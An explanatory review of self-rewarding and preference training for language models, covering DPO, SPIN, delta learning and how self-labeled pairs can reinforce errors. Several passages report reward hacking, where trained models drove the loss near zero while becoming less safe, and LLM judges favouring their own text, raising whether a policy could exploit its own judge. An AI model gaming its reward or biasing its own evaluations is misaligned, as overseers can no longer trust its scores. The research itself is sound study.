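# Self-Generated Preference Labels and Error Reinforcement in Self-Rewarding Training

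## What is a self-rewarding loop, and what could go wrong in it?

Self-rewarding training is a method of improving a language model with its own feedback. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and learns to favour the high-scoring answers over the low-scoring ones. In a self-rewarding loop, each new version of the model writes and scores the training material for the next version. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) set out the procedure that much later work builds on. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes it as the first widely noted training loop that was truly recursive, and also as the origin of the failure typical of such loops.

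A model that grades its own work may fail to catch its own mistakes. A less obvious concern is how much a model can learn from comparing two answers when it wrote both and picked the winner. Both concerns depend on how preference training works.

### Preference training and the DPO loss

Developers build a chat model in stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. Pretraining on a vast body of text teaches the model to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good answers teaches it to respond to requests. Preference training then teaches it which of two possible answers is better.

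The *policy* is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and samples its answer from those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, people supply the labels, a separate reward model learns to predict them, and the policy then learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. A *judge*, which is a language model instructed to score or compare answers, can supply the labels instead of people.

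Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, adjusts the policy directly on the pairs by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

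Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the "loser"). The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The ratio $\rho(y)$ compares how likely an answer $y$ is now with how likely it was at the start of this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and its output is used as the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into odds of winning. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs in the dataset. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. When $\beta$ is small, the policy has to move a long way before the loss falls much.

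When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the quantity inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it also falls if both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

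Judgment enters the formula only through the label, which decides which answer is $y_w$. The formula has no term for truth or quality, so if the label is backwards, the same calculation trains the policy toward the worse answer. The labels come from people in the setting that Rafailov and colleagues describe, but from the policy itself in a self-rewarding loop.

### One round of the 2024 procedure

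Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and two small sets of seed data. One set held 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from the public Open Assistant collection. The other held 1,630 examples for teaching the model to judge, each with a prompt, an answer, a short justification and a score. Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no scores or justifications, so the researchers had a model write the judgments and kept those whose order agreed with the human rankings. Fine-tuning on both sets produced $M_1$. They count this as the first of three iterations, although the model learns from its own labels only in the next two.

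For example, $M_1$ might receive the prompt "How do I stop a nosebleed?" In the experiment, a separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts by imitating examples, and it stayed fixed throughout. $M_1$ samples four answers, then scores each one using a judging prompt that awards up to five points, one each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, usefulness, a clear and well-organised reply in the manner of an AI assistant, and expert quality without padding. It writes a justification of up to 100 words and ends with the total. Because scores vary between attempts, $M_1$ scores each answer three times and the procedure averages the results.

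| Invented answer | Three scores | Average | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit up, lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose for ten minutes | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | chosen |
| Pinch the nose until it stops | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | none |
| Tilt the head back and wait | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | none |
| A paragraph on what causes nosebleeds | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 | rejected |

The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form the preference pair, and the middle two are discarded. If the highest and lowest averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair. Yuan and colleagues collected 3,964 pairs from $M_1$ this way and trained on them using DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ to get $M_2$. $M_2$ then wrote and scored its own answers, which gave 6,942 pairs for training $M_3$. The researchers reported gains in both answering and judging over these rounds.

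Three details of this design affect what can go wrong. First, no point on the judge's scale is explicitly for accuracy. The closest is the fifth, whose description mentions "expert knowledge", but a fluent false answer could plausibly earn that point. Second, the judging prompt includes a reminder to use knowledge from web search, but the model had no search tool, so nothing outside its weights could correct a score. Third, DPO ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Each answer's score is the average of three whole-number scores, so 4.33 against 4.00 is enough to make a pair, and that pair enters the loss in the same way as 4.33 against 1.33.

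The loop had some outside input. Human rankings had shaped the seed judgments, another model wrote the prompts, and the researchers used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop training. However, the policy alone labeled the new pairs.

### Four meanings of "distinguishable"

Asking whether the answers in self-rewarding training are distinguishable can mean asking at least four different questions, and resolving one of them settles little about the others.

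In the round above, $M_1$ wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, so authorship does not distinguish them. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different common practice, in which the chosen answer comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from the policy itself or a weaker model. One public dataset pairs answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 with answers from the much smaller LLaMA-13B. A chosen answer written by a person or by a model other than the policy is a *curated answer*. Suppose the curated answers about nosebleeds always open with a one-line summary and continue in bullet points. The policy can then reduce its loss by copying the layout, without learning anything about nosebleeds. The *separability* of the chosen and rejected answers is how easily a simple classifier can tell them apart, and it roughly measures how available such shortcuts are.

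The best and worst answers in the table clearly differ in quality. A reader can see which would be more help to someone with a nosebleed without knowing who wrote them. But when a better model writes four answers, the worst may be nearly as good as the best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue from the DPO formula in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* that learning then stalls, because as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge, the upward push on one and the downward push on the other nearly cancel. If a GPT-4 answer and an $M_1$ answer were equally good, it would be impossible to sort them by quality, though it might still be easy to tell which model wrote which.

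A model acting as a judge may also be able to tell its own text from text by others, an ability that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) call *self-recognition* in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They distinguish it from *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own text above text that human readers consider equally good. A model could favour its own phrasing without recognising it as its own, and their use of "self" doesn't imply that the model has any notion of one. They are concerned that a model may not be neutral when it evaluates its own output. In the nosebleed round, a uniform bonus for $M_1$'s own writing would not change the ranking, because all four candidates would receive it. The bonus would matter if the comparison included an answer by a person or another model.

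The last question is whether the model's label adds any information to the probabilities the model already assigns. Before $M_1$ judges the four answers, it already gives each one a probability. If its scores follow those probabilities, the label adds nothing new, and training only concentrates probability on the answers the model already ranked highest, a process called *sharpening*. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the limiting case, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its own probability. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that self-training cannot create information the model lacks. It proposes that self-training might instead bring out "hidden knowledge", which the model holds in a form that ordinary sampling rarely reaches.

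### How an error could reinforce itself

Suppose $M_1$ has a stable tendency to repeat the old folk advice to tilt the head back. First-aid guidance is to lean forward, since tilting back lets blood run down the throat. Three of the four sampled answers recommend tilting, and one recommends leaning forward. The judge runs on the same weights and has the same tendency, so it gives 5 to the best-written of the three bad answers and 2 to the good one. The selection rule marks the bad advice as chosen and the good advice as rejected, and DPO then makes tilting more likely relative to leaning forward. In the next round, $M_2$ writes the bad advice more often, so the judge has fewer good answers to find. $M_2$ also does the judging, with weights that have just been trained on the mistake.

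It follows from the loss that wrong labels lead to wrong answers. It is less certain that they also make the model a worse judge, because the new pairs contain answers and no judgments, so the damage has to carry over from one task to the other. Yuan and colleagues put both tasks in one model because they wanted skill to carry over, and there is no obvious reason why errors could not carry over too.

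Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that the danger comes from tying reward to confidence. If a model earns more reward for answers it is more confident in, its confident correct answers get roughly the reward they should, but its confident mistakes get far too much. The same reasoning applies to methods that reward the most frequent answer in a group of samples. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) points out that these methods reward a mistake when the samples agree on it.

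A judge whose errors were unrelated to the policy's would be a milder problem. It would mislabel some preference pairs at random, and over thousands of pairs much of the effect should average out, although learning would be slower. The loop reinforces an error only when the judge and the policy share it, which can easily happen when the same weights do both jobs.

However, even random errors may not stay random. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) consider two answers that human readers would both call good. The procedure still forces a choice between them, and training treats that choice as correct. The policy therefore learns whatever slight preference decided the choice, such as one for length or a certain tone, and the same policy is the judge in the next round. They expect such bias to accumulate over rounds, since no step in the procedure guarantees that the rankings are accurate.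 A slight preference repeated over enough rounds can cause this problem even if the model has no false beliefs.

### Why judging might be easier than writing

The case for optimism is that a model may be better at judging answers than at writing them, much as people find it easier to recognise a name on a list than to recall it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give the example of a model that might do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" One likely reason is that a yes-or-no verdict takes a single choice among very few options, while a written answer takes many choices from the whole vocabulary, any of which could go wrong. The three authors distinguish this factual gap from two others. The computational gap covers problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, as in much of mathematics. The aesthetic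 gap covers cases such as a reader who can recognise great prose but cannot write it.

If judging is easier than generating, the loop can correct the error in the nosebleed example. $M_1$ recommends tilting the head back in three answers out of four, but it scores the fourth, which gives better advice, highest, and DPO moves the policy towards that answer. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a generative failure (answering "London" to the question about France) from a verification failure (accepting "London" when someone else proposes it). The error loop requires both failures on the same prompt.

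In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure the asymmetry with the *generation-verification gap*, which is the average quality of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by its own scores, minus the average quality before. If a model answers 25% of questions correctly, and 40% of the answers that survive its own filter are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. They argue that a round helps only if the sampled answers vary in quality, the scores carry real information about that quality, and the training step reproduces the filtered answers faithfully. The improvement in a round is then at least the gap minus whatever the training step loses.

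This states the hope precisely, and it also shows how a loop can seem to be working while it reinforces particular errors. The gap is an average over prompts, so a judge that picks well on most questions but reliably picks the wrong answer on a few will still show a positive gap. The overall score can then rise while training entrenches those few mistakes.

Yuan and colleagues hope that the model's judging will improve too, instead of having only a fixed advantage over its writing. They describe "a kind of virtuous circle" in which training on better answers also produces a better judge, which then supplies better labels. They expect the improvement to level off in practice, and they leave open whether the policy might learn to exploit its own judge. The circle depends on judging continuing to improve alongside writing. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, a later variant called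 meta-rewarding was developed because a judge that doesn't improve is eventually of little use for training a policy that has caught up with it. In meta-rewarding, the model also grades its own judgments and trains on those grades.

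## What does a model learn when preferred answers are easy to tell from its own?

When every chosen answer in a dataset comes from a curated source and every rejected answer comes from the policy, the labels record only where each answer came from, not how good it is. If the curated answers share a layout, such as bullet points, copying that layout lowers the loss on every pair. Learning a fact, such as that people should lean forward during a nosebleed, lowers the loss only on the pair about nosebleeds.

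A small change in style can bring the DPO loss close to zero. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.01 once the logarithms of the two ratios differ by 46. If both answers are 200 tokens long, a token being a word or a piece of one, the policy can reach that point by making each token of the chosen answer 12% more likely and each token of the rejected answer 11% less likely. Style affects almost every token, while a factual correction may affect only a handful. The updates also shrink as the loss falls. By then each pair's effect on the policy is about a fiftieth of what it was at the start, so the policy soon learns little more from pairs that can be told apart by style alone.

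Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive where such training would end if it ran until the loss could fall no further:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the derivation treats the two answers in a pair as independent draws. An ideal classifier for identifying which source wrote $y$ would use the same ratio, $\pi_w/\pi_l$. So when the source determines the label, DPO moves the policy toward answers that such a classifier would assign to the curated source. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gains a factor of 1,024. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves the policy in the same direction.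 Whether the policy improves depends on how the two sources differ.

### Safety training with answers from different sources

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples, half general and half about safety. Then they ran DPO on answer pairs for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset built around harmful requests. They kept the prompts the same and varied the source of the answers in seven ways. To measure safety, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set and had GPT-4o grade the replies from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of replies graded 5, the most harmful.

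| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Attack success, average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Policy's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | Policy's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best of six small models' answers | Worst of the same | 28% | 3–45% |
| Best of eleven models' answers | Worst of the same | 22% | 4–39% |
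| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | The dataset's other answer | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best of the policy's own | Worst of the policy's own | 14% | 1–29% |

A separate reward model picked the best and worst answers wherever the table lists them. Training on pairs in which an outside answer was always preferred to the policy's own gave by far the worst results. The researchers repeated the experiment with prompts from another safety dataset, and pairs drawn only from the policy's answers again produced the safest model.

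The training loss dropped to near zero within the first few steps and stayed there when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the policy wrote the rejected ones. It fell slowly when the policy wrote both. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features of a text, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It scored GPT-4o's answers close to 1 and the policy's close to 0, with almost no overlap, but the scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped much more when the policy had written both. They interpret the tiny loss and poor safety together as reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

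Attack success was lowest at moderate separability. It was higher when the classifier could easily tell the two answers apart, and also when it barely could, perhaps because the answers hardly differed in safety or because the labels contradicted one another. This is a correlation across a few dozen trained models, and the kinds of pairs also differ in ways other than separability.

Two rows of the table allow a cleaner comparison because both use the human-preferred answers as the chosen side, paired with the dataset's other answer in one row (26%) and the policy's own answer in the other (57%). The quality of the chosen answers therefore cannot explain the gap. A stylistic shortcut could explain it, but so could wrong labels, since in the three worst rows nothing checked that the policy's answer was the worse one. These models had already had some safety training, so some of their rejected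 answers were probably sound refusals, and DPO would then have trained the policy to refuse less.

The researchers looked for a specific shortcut and did not find one. Training on human-preferred answers against the policy's own gave an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 60% when they removed stray formatting such as speaker tags and list symbols, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these cues explains the attack success rate by itself, though a policy could still exploit many weak ones together.

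The source of the answers made almost no difference to general abilities. After training on 10,000 prompts from a general dataset, Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58% over five benchmarks for every kind of answer pair, and Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 63% throughout. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. When Mistral-7B-v0.3 was trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers over its own, it scored 37% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 50% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. With the dataset's original pairs, it scored 47% and 39%. Evaluators normally run these benchmarks as multiple choice, which would barely detect a change in how a model writes, so the similar averages do not rule out that the models learned a shortcut.

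The advantage of the policy's own answers over a mixed pool also depends on the grader. A second measure counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains a stock refusal phrase. On this measure, the average attack success rate was 36% for pairs from the pool of eleven models and 54% for pairs from the policy alone. Keyword matching is cruder because it counts a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack. The three worst kinds of pairs did badly on both measures.

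The safest models trained on their own answers, but an outside reward model ranked those answers. The experiment therefore supports training a policy on text it wrote itself, but its main limitation for self-rewarding training is that it did not test self-labeling.

### SPIN, which trains on the difference itself

In SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, telling the two sources apart is the explicit objective. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, describe it as a game between successive versions of one model. The older version, called the opponent, answers prompts from a fine-tuning dataset. The newer version, called the main player, learns to tell those answers from the dataset's own, and then becomes the opponent in the next round. No one judges any answer, because the dataset's answer always wins. The loss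 is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

where $y$ is the dataset's answer, $y'$ is the opponent's, $p_t$ is the opponent and $p_\theta$ is the version in training. Apart from the letter $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, this is the DPO loss with the previous version as the reference model.

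Learning stops when the opponent's distribution matches the dataset's. Then $y$ and $y'$ are draws from the same distribution, so the quantity inside $\ell$ averages zero for any new policy. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss is at least $\ell(0)$, about 0.69, which the policy already achieves by staying unchanged. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the distributions differ, the policy can still lower its loss by changing, for a suitable $\lambda$.

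How far one round moves the policy depends on $\lambda$. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which appear 60% and 40% of the time in the dataset, and the current policy gives each one half the time. Under the update that Chen and colleagues derive, a complete round with $\lambda=1$ raises the first answer's probability to 60%, matching the dataset. With $\lambda=0.1$ it rises to 98%, and with $\lambda=5$ only to 52%. They used $\lambda=0.1$ in the early rounds and $\lambda=5$ in the last, when the model was close to convergence.

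The starting model was Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, and the 50,000 training prompts came from the same dataset. The paper describes the target answers as human, although OpenAI's models wrote UltraChat's dialogues. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat lowered the score to 57.23. Contrasting the target answers with the model's own therefore improved the score when training on the target answers alone no longer did.

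SPIN's repeated rounds give it some protection against shortcuts. Once the policy has picked up the bullet points, its next batch of answers contains them too, so they no longer distinguish its answers from the dataset's. The safety experiment lacked this protection because its rejected answers stayed fixed. But even in SPIN, the remaining differences may not be substantive. Chen and colleagues print answers to a question about economic growth in Horsham, an English town. In the dataset's answer, the assistant says it has no access to the latest data and suggests official statistics. After three rounds, the policy had learned to open with much the same disclaimer, but it then cited a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC forecasting growth of 2.3% a year.

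### Why SPIN can become unstable

SPIN loses its training signal at the point where it ought to settle. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers an opponent whose answer is identical to the dataset's. The two terms in the loss then cancel for every possible policy, so the loss is constant and any policy is optimal. This condition is stricter than the one in the original theorem, where only the distributions match. Individual answers can then still differ, and leaving the policy unchanged remains the best solution, but any finite batch of pairs will still nudge the policy in a random direction.

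They also note that SPIN rewards a change in probability, while a model generates text according to the probability itself. Suppose training raises the probability of the dataset's answer from one in a million to two in a million and lowers that of the policy's own answer from ten in a million to eight. The dataset's answer has the higher reward, but the policy is still four times as likely to write its own answer. In their second round of SPIN, nearly half of the examples had this mismatch.

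Their remedy, T-SPIN, adds a third answer $y_0$ from the model as it was before the first round, and drops the reference model:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\alpha\log \pi_\theta(y) - \alpha\log \pi_\theta(y')) + \beta\,\ell(\alpha\log \pi_\theta(y') - \alpha\log \pi_\theta(y_0))\big]$$

Every probability here is conditional on the prompt. The constant $\alpha$ scales the comparisons, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the comparison with the old answer. This $\beta$ plays a different role from the one in DPO. The comparison with the old answer still gives the policy a direction when $y$ and $y'$ have become alike. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks. All runs start from the same Zephyr model, which scores 38.56.

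| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the old answers | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN's average slipped by only half a point after its peak, but the individual scores moved much more. From the third round to the fifth, MMLU, which tests knowledge, fell from 57.74 to 53.59, while IFEval, which tests compliance with checkable instructions such as those about format, rose from 14.46 to 22.88. The middle row suggests that removing the reference model was enough to prevent the late decline, and that the old answers mainly raised the level. But T-SPIN assumes, without checking, that the latest model's answer is better than the original model's. If a round has made the policy worse on some prompt, the added term reinforces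 the damage.

An earlier experiment had suggested that SPIN is fragile. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) noticed that SPIN's published code takes its rejected answers from the two previous versions of the model, although the formal algorithm uses only the latest. They compared the two choices on a 2-billion-parameter model, using a variant of SPIN that also keeps the policy close to the starting model. Over three rounds, the average score rose from 46.65 to 47.60 with two previous versions, but only from 46.63 to 46.69 with one.

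### Two weak sources can still teach a stronger model

Training on pairs whose labels follow their source can still improve a model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They always labeled the larger Qwen model's answer as preferred, without using a judge. The trained model's average score over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The same starting model reached 63.0 with Tülu 3's original preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as judge. The larger Qwen model scored 57.5, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT before this training, and the smaller scored 45.8.

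The proposed explanation is that DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, the "delta", and can push the model further in that direction than either answer goes. In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which answers with three headings were preferred to answers with two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels brought the number down to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The same mechanism that lets a strong model learn from weak answers can also make it greatly exaggerate a trivial feature.

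Geng and colleagues also used the policy's own answers as the preferred ones. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. So labels based only on which model wrote each answer can help even when the policy has no better answers than its own to learn from, but the gain was small.

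In a wider test with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, performance rose with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The policy got worse in two pairings, where the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred to those of the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this taught a much weaker policy to avoid good behaviour.

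Safety was again an exception. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the best general-purpose pairs. Geng and colleagues note that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one (57.6 against 71.1), so the labels favored the less safe model. This cannot fully explain the drop, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, with pairs from Llama models, where the larger model was harder to jailbreak (80.5 against 74.4). Tülu 3's own data lowered it to 79.1. The researchers suspect that too few of the prompts, which all these datasets shared, brought out useful differences in safety between the models.

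### Does the chosen or the rejected answer matter more?

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and concluded that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, which seems to conflict with delta learning. They used a reward model to sort the answers to each prompt into five tiers, and measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers and the score is corrected for length. On the larger of their two datasets, improving the chosen answer from low to best while always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer was rejected. In another test, widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers while keeping the chosen answers identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

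The two studies conflict less than their main claims do. Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than the policy, and little benefit from improving the chosen answers further once they were as good as the policy's own. They averaged scores over eleven benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same improvement in the chosen answers raised the score only from 79.3 to 80.4.

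The source of rejected answers can matter despite the finding that their quality matters little. In the formula for the optimum, replacing one mediocre answer with another may barely change the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ where it affects the result. Replacing the dataset's rejected answers with the policy's own changes the ratio everywhere, and doing so doubled the attack success rate in the safety experiment.

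Pan and colleagues also analyse a setting close to SPIN, in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the policy keeps writing fresh rejected ones as it trains. When $\beta$ is small, the DPO gradient is roughly

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

If $y_l$ comes from the current policy, the second term averages to zero. The policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so pushing down its own samples in proportion to how often they occur has no net effect. This leaves ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a small pull toward the reference model. In their experiments, the two methods scored almost alike, with 37.6 and 35.8 on one dataset and 19.0 and 18.7 on the other.

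This seems to conflict with SPIN, which improved a model that further fine-tuning made worse. Two differences in setup probably explain the conflict. SPIN generates its rejected answers only once per round, so they become outdated as the policy changes, and the second term no longer cancels. Also, SPIN's starting model had already been trained on the dataset, whereas Pan and colleagues used prompts that their model had not seen during fine-tuning.

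### When a difference in source is useful

Labeling answers by their source is useful when the preferred source is better at the ability that matters and otherwise similar to the other source. Geng and colleagues checked the first condition for their best pairs by comparing GPT-4o's judgments with the rule that the larger model's answer is better. GPT-4o agreed with the rule in 80.5% of cases. The jailbreak results show why each ability needs a separate check.

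A dataset can work well even when the source of an answer perfectly predicts its label. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write an answer and GPT-4-turbo improve it with as few changes as possible. The revision was always the chosen answer, so the source predicted the label every time. But the vocabulary overlap between the two answers averaged 43%, compared with 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer from scratch. Of the four datasets compared, the revisions produced the strongest models. Minimal editing leaves fewer irrelevant differences for the policy to learn, although the two answers can also become too similar for the policy to learn anything from them.

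Geng and colleagues prove, for a simple classifier, that a student can improve by preferring one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's, even if it is already better than both. A student that is 80% accurate would benefit from at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60%, provided the problem has more than 2,000 dimensions. The proof requires the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers, to outweigh any overlap between their errors and the student's. Randomly drawn teachers rarely share the student's errors in so many dimensions. When a policy writes both answers and labels them itself, it can't learn to pick out the preferred answer by who wrote it, but its labels are far more likely to share its errors.

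## What happens when the two answers in a pair become too alike?

When the policy writes both answers in a pair, they may be too similar for it to learn anything from them. Asked about nosebleeds, an early version of the policy might write one answer that correctly recommends leaning forward and one that recommends tilting the head back. A later version might recommend leaning forward every time, so the judge has to choose between answers that differ mainly in wording.

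### Why similar answers give a small update

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For one pair, let $m=\beta[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. The reference model stays fixed, so only the policy's own probabilities change with the weights, and the chain rule gives

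$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,(g_w-g_l), \qquad g_w=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\quad g_l=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, largest for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The difference $g_w-g_l$ sets the direction of the update, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are nearly equal, they nearly cancel, and the update is small even when the weight is close to 1.

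Suppose two answers both begin "Sit up, lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose for", and one continues "ten minutes" and the other "fifteen minutes". The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the shared opening contributes the same amount to $g_w$ and $g_l$ and cancels, leaving only the ending to learn from. This helps if the label reflects the difference in the ending, but the pair is wasted if the judge chose more or less at random. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some dataset builders try to maximise the gap in quality between the two answers, while others prefer minimal differences.

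In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang and colleagues turn the cancellation into a bound:

$$\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert \;\le\; C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers, and $C$ is finite but depends on the pair. The proof treats text as if it varied continuously with its representation, which is an idealisation. This bound is the basis for the paper's claim that training collapses as the representations converge.

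### Four rounds of the standard loop

To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the standard self-rewarding loop for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen and rejected answers from each round, so that changes in the policy's own judging would not distort the comparison. The average score gap between them shrank ninefold, while their representations became more similar. The table shows the policy's benchmark results, as judged by GPT-4o. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard compare its answers with those of older GPT-4 models, and MT-Bench rates two-turn conversations out of ten.

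| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | 5.96 | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| The same, corrected for length | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| MT-Bench | 4.81 | 5.33 | 5.60 | 5.74 | 5.66 |

This is more a slowdown than a collapse. The AlpacaEval win rate rose in every round, and it rose more in the fourth than in the third. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores dipped in the last round, but the Arena-Hard dip was 0.6 points, well within the benchmark's margin of error of about 1.3.

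The same loop raised Llama 3.1 70B's Arena-Hard score in every round, from 13.0 to 38.9. Llama 3.2 3B's length-corrected win rate rose from 2.99% to 3.93% in the first round but had fallen to 2.57% by the third. The paper reports the shrinking gap only for the 8B model, so it is unclear whether the gap is related to these differences.

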